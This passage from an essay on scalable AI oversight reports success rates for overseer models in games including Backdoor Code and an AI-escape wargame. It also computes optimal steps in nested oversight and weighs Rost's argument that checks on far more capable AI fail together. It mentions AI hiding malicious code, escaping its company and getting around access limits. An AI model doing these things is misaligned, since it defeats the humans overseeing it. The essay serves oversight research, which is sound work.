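| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group discussion | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge could be right half the time by guessing. More encouragingly, stronger models were better at judging debates, while stronger debaters were hardly any better at winning them. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from general ability than overseers did. Stronger attackers wrote working malicious functions more often, but they were no better at hiding them.

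#### Finding the best number of steps

With more steps, each overseer faces an opponent only slightly stronger than itself, but every step has to succeed. The best number of steps balances these two effects. In the simplest case, skill at the game rises point for point with general ability on both sides. Let D be the total gap in general ability, h the overseer's advantage over an equally able opponent, and n the number of steps. The chance that all the steps succeed is

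[1 / (1 + 10<sup>(D/n − h)/400</sup>)]<sup>n</sup>.

Engels calculated the overall chance of success for every number of steps from 1 to 20 and chose the number with the highest chance. The table shows the results for a total gap of 500 points.

| Overseer's advantage h | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | **5.3%** | 3.7% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| 200 points | 15.1% | **18.4%** | 16.4% | 13.5% |
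| 400 points | 36.0% | 49.5% | **49.9%** | 47.4% |

Extra steps help only if the task favours the overseer, and even then the size of that advantage matters much more than the number of steps. Designing tasks that favour overseers is therefore a better use of effort than adding steps.

#### What this means for people

The percentages themselves do not carry over to human judges. Engels used models that are now old, told them to play a role, and calculated the results for several steps from games that had only one step. If failure in one step made failure in the next more or less likely, the true figures would differ.

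A chain of AI overseers fails if any step fails, whereas a pyramid has many groups in each tier, so one bad choice does not ruin the whole process. The top tier is the closest human equivalent to Engels's first overseer. It could approve a modest AI system that then checks a stronger one. After that first step, the judges would rely on systems whose verdicts they cannot fully check.

Any overseer, including the top tier, may seem very reliable in a single case and still not be reliable enough over many. If oversight has a 1% chance of failing disastrously each time a company releases a new model, and companies release one a month, the chance of avoiding disaster falls below one half in less than six years.

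### Do all the checks fail together?

Specialists, quick checks and AI assistants would protect the public best if one caught what another missed. But Rost argues that checks on a far more capable system fail together, because they all depend on the overseers' ability to assess it for themselves.

Parliament can hold a central bank accountable even when the bank explains its decisions poorly. But people who cannot follow a vastly superior AI's explanation also cannot judge its answers to their questions or know when a penalty is justified.

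Rost's claim is limited in scope. Only three of the six requirements for good government that Rost examines fail for this shared reason: legitimacy, accountability and people's freedom from arbitrary power. The others, such as keeping the AI's powers limited, face different problems. Rost considers an AI that governs people, whereas the people in a top tier would keep the authority and let the AI do only what they had approved. Rost also separates reasoning that people cannot see, which better research tools might reveal, from reasoning that no human could follow even if they saw all of it, and only the second is a permanent obstacle.

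Some checks do not require anyone to follow the AI's reasoning. The proof checker Lean can verify a proof that no mathematician understands, once somebody has confirmed the formal statement. The random test for a multiplication works however the AI reached its result. Limits on a system's access to money or the internet reduce the harm it can do even if nobody knows what it is thinking, at least until it can get around them. Rost knows of no proven way to stop a superintelligent system from doing so.

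The default decision also matters when judges don't understand a system. If the top tier approves any system in which it finds no fault, it will approve systems that the judges understand too poorly to fault. Requiring developers to prove that a system is safe, in a form the judges can check, would make refusal the default instead. The judges would still understand too little, but they would no longer approve dangerous systems out of ignorance. People would, however, lose the benefits of some systems that are safe but hard to explain. As AI improves, that loss would grow, and so would the pressure to relax the rule.

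Rost seems right about checks that rely on understanding reasons but too pessimistic about other checks. Experiments could show how far the problem extends. Suppose organisers plant 200 flaws, and the judges and an outside auditor each miss 40. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both miss about eight of the same flaws. If they both missed 30, the audit would add little. Repeating the experiment with stronger AI systems would show whether the overlap grows, as Rost's argument predicts. The experiment could not test the most extreme case, because people cannot plant flaws beyond human understanding.

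A pyramid's lower tiers would keep some of their value even if Rost is right. Constituents could still discover that a judge took a bribe, skipped the evidence or worked for the developer, since they don't need to understand AI to do so. But if an honest and diligent judge misunderstood the system, neither the constituents nor the judge could tell.
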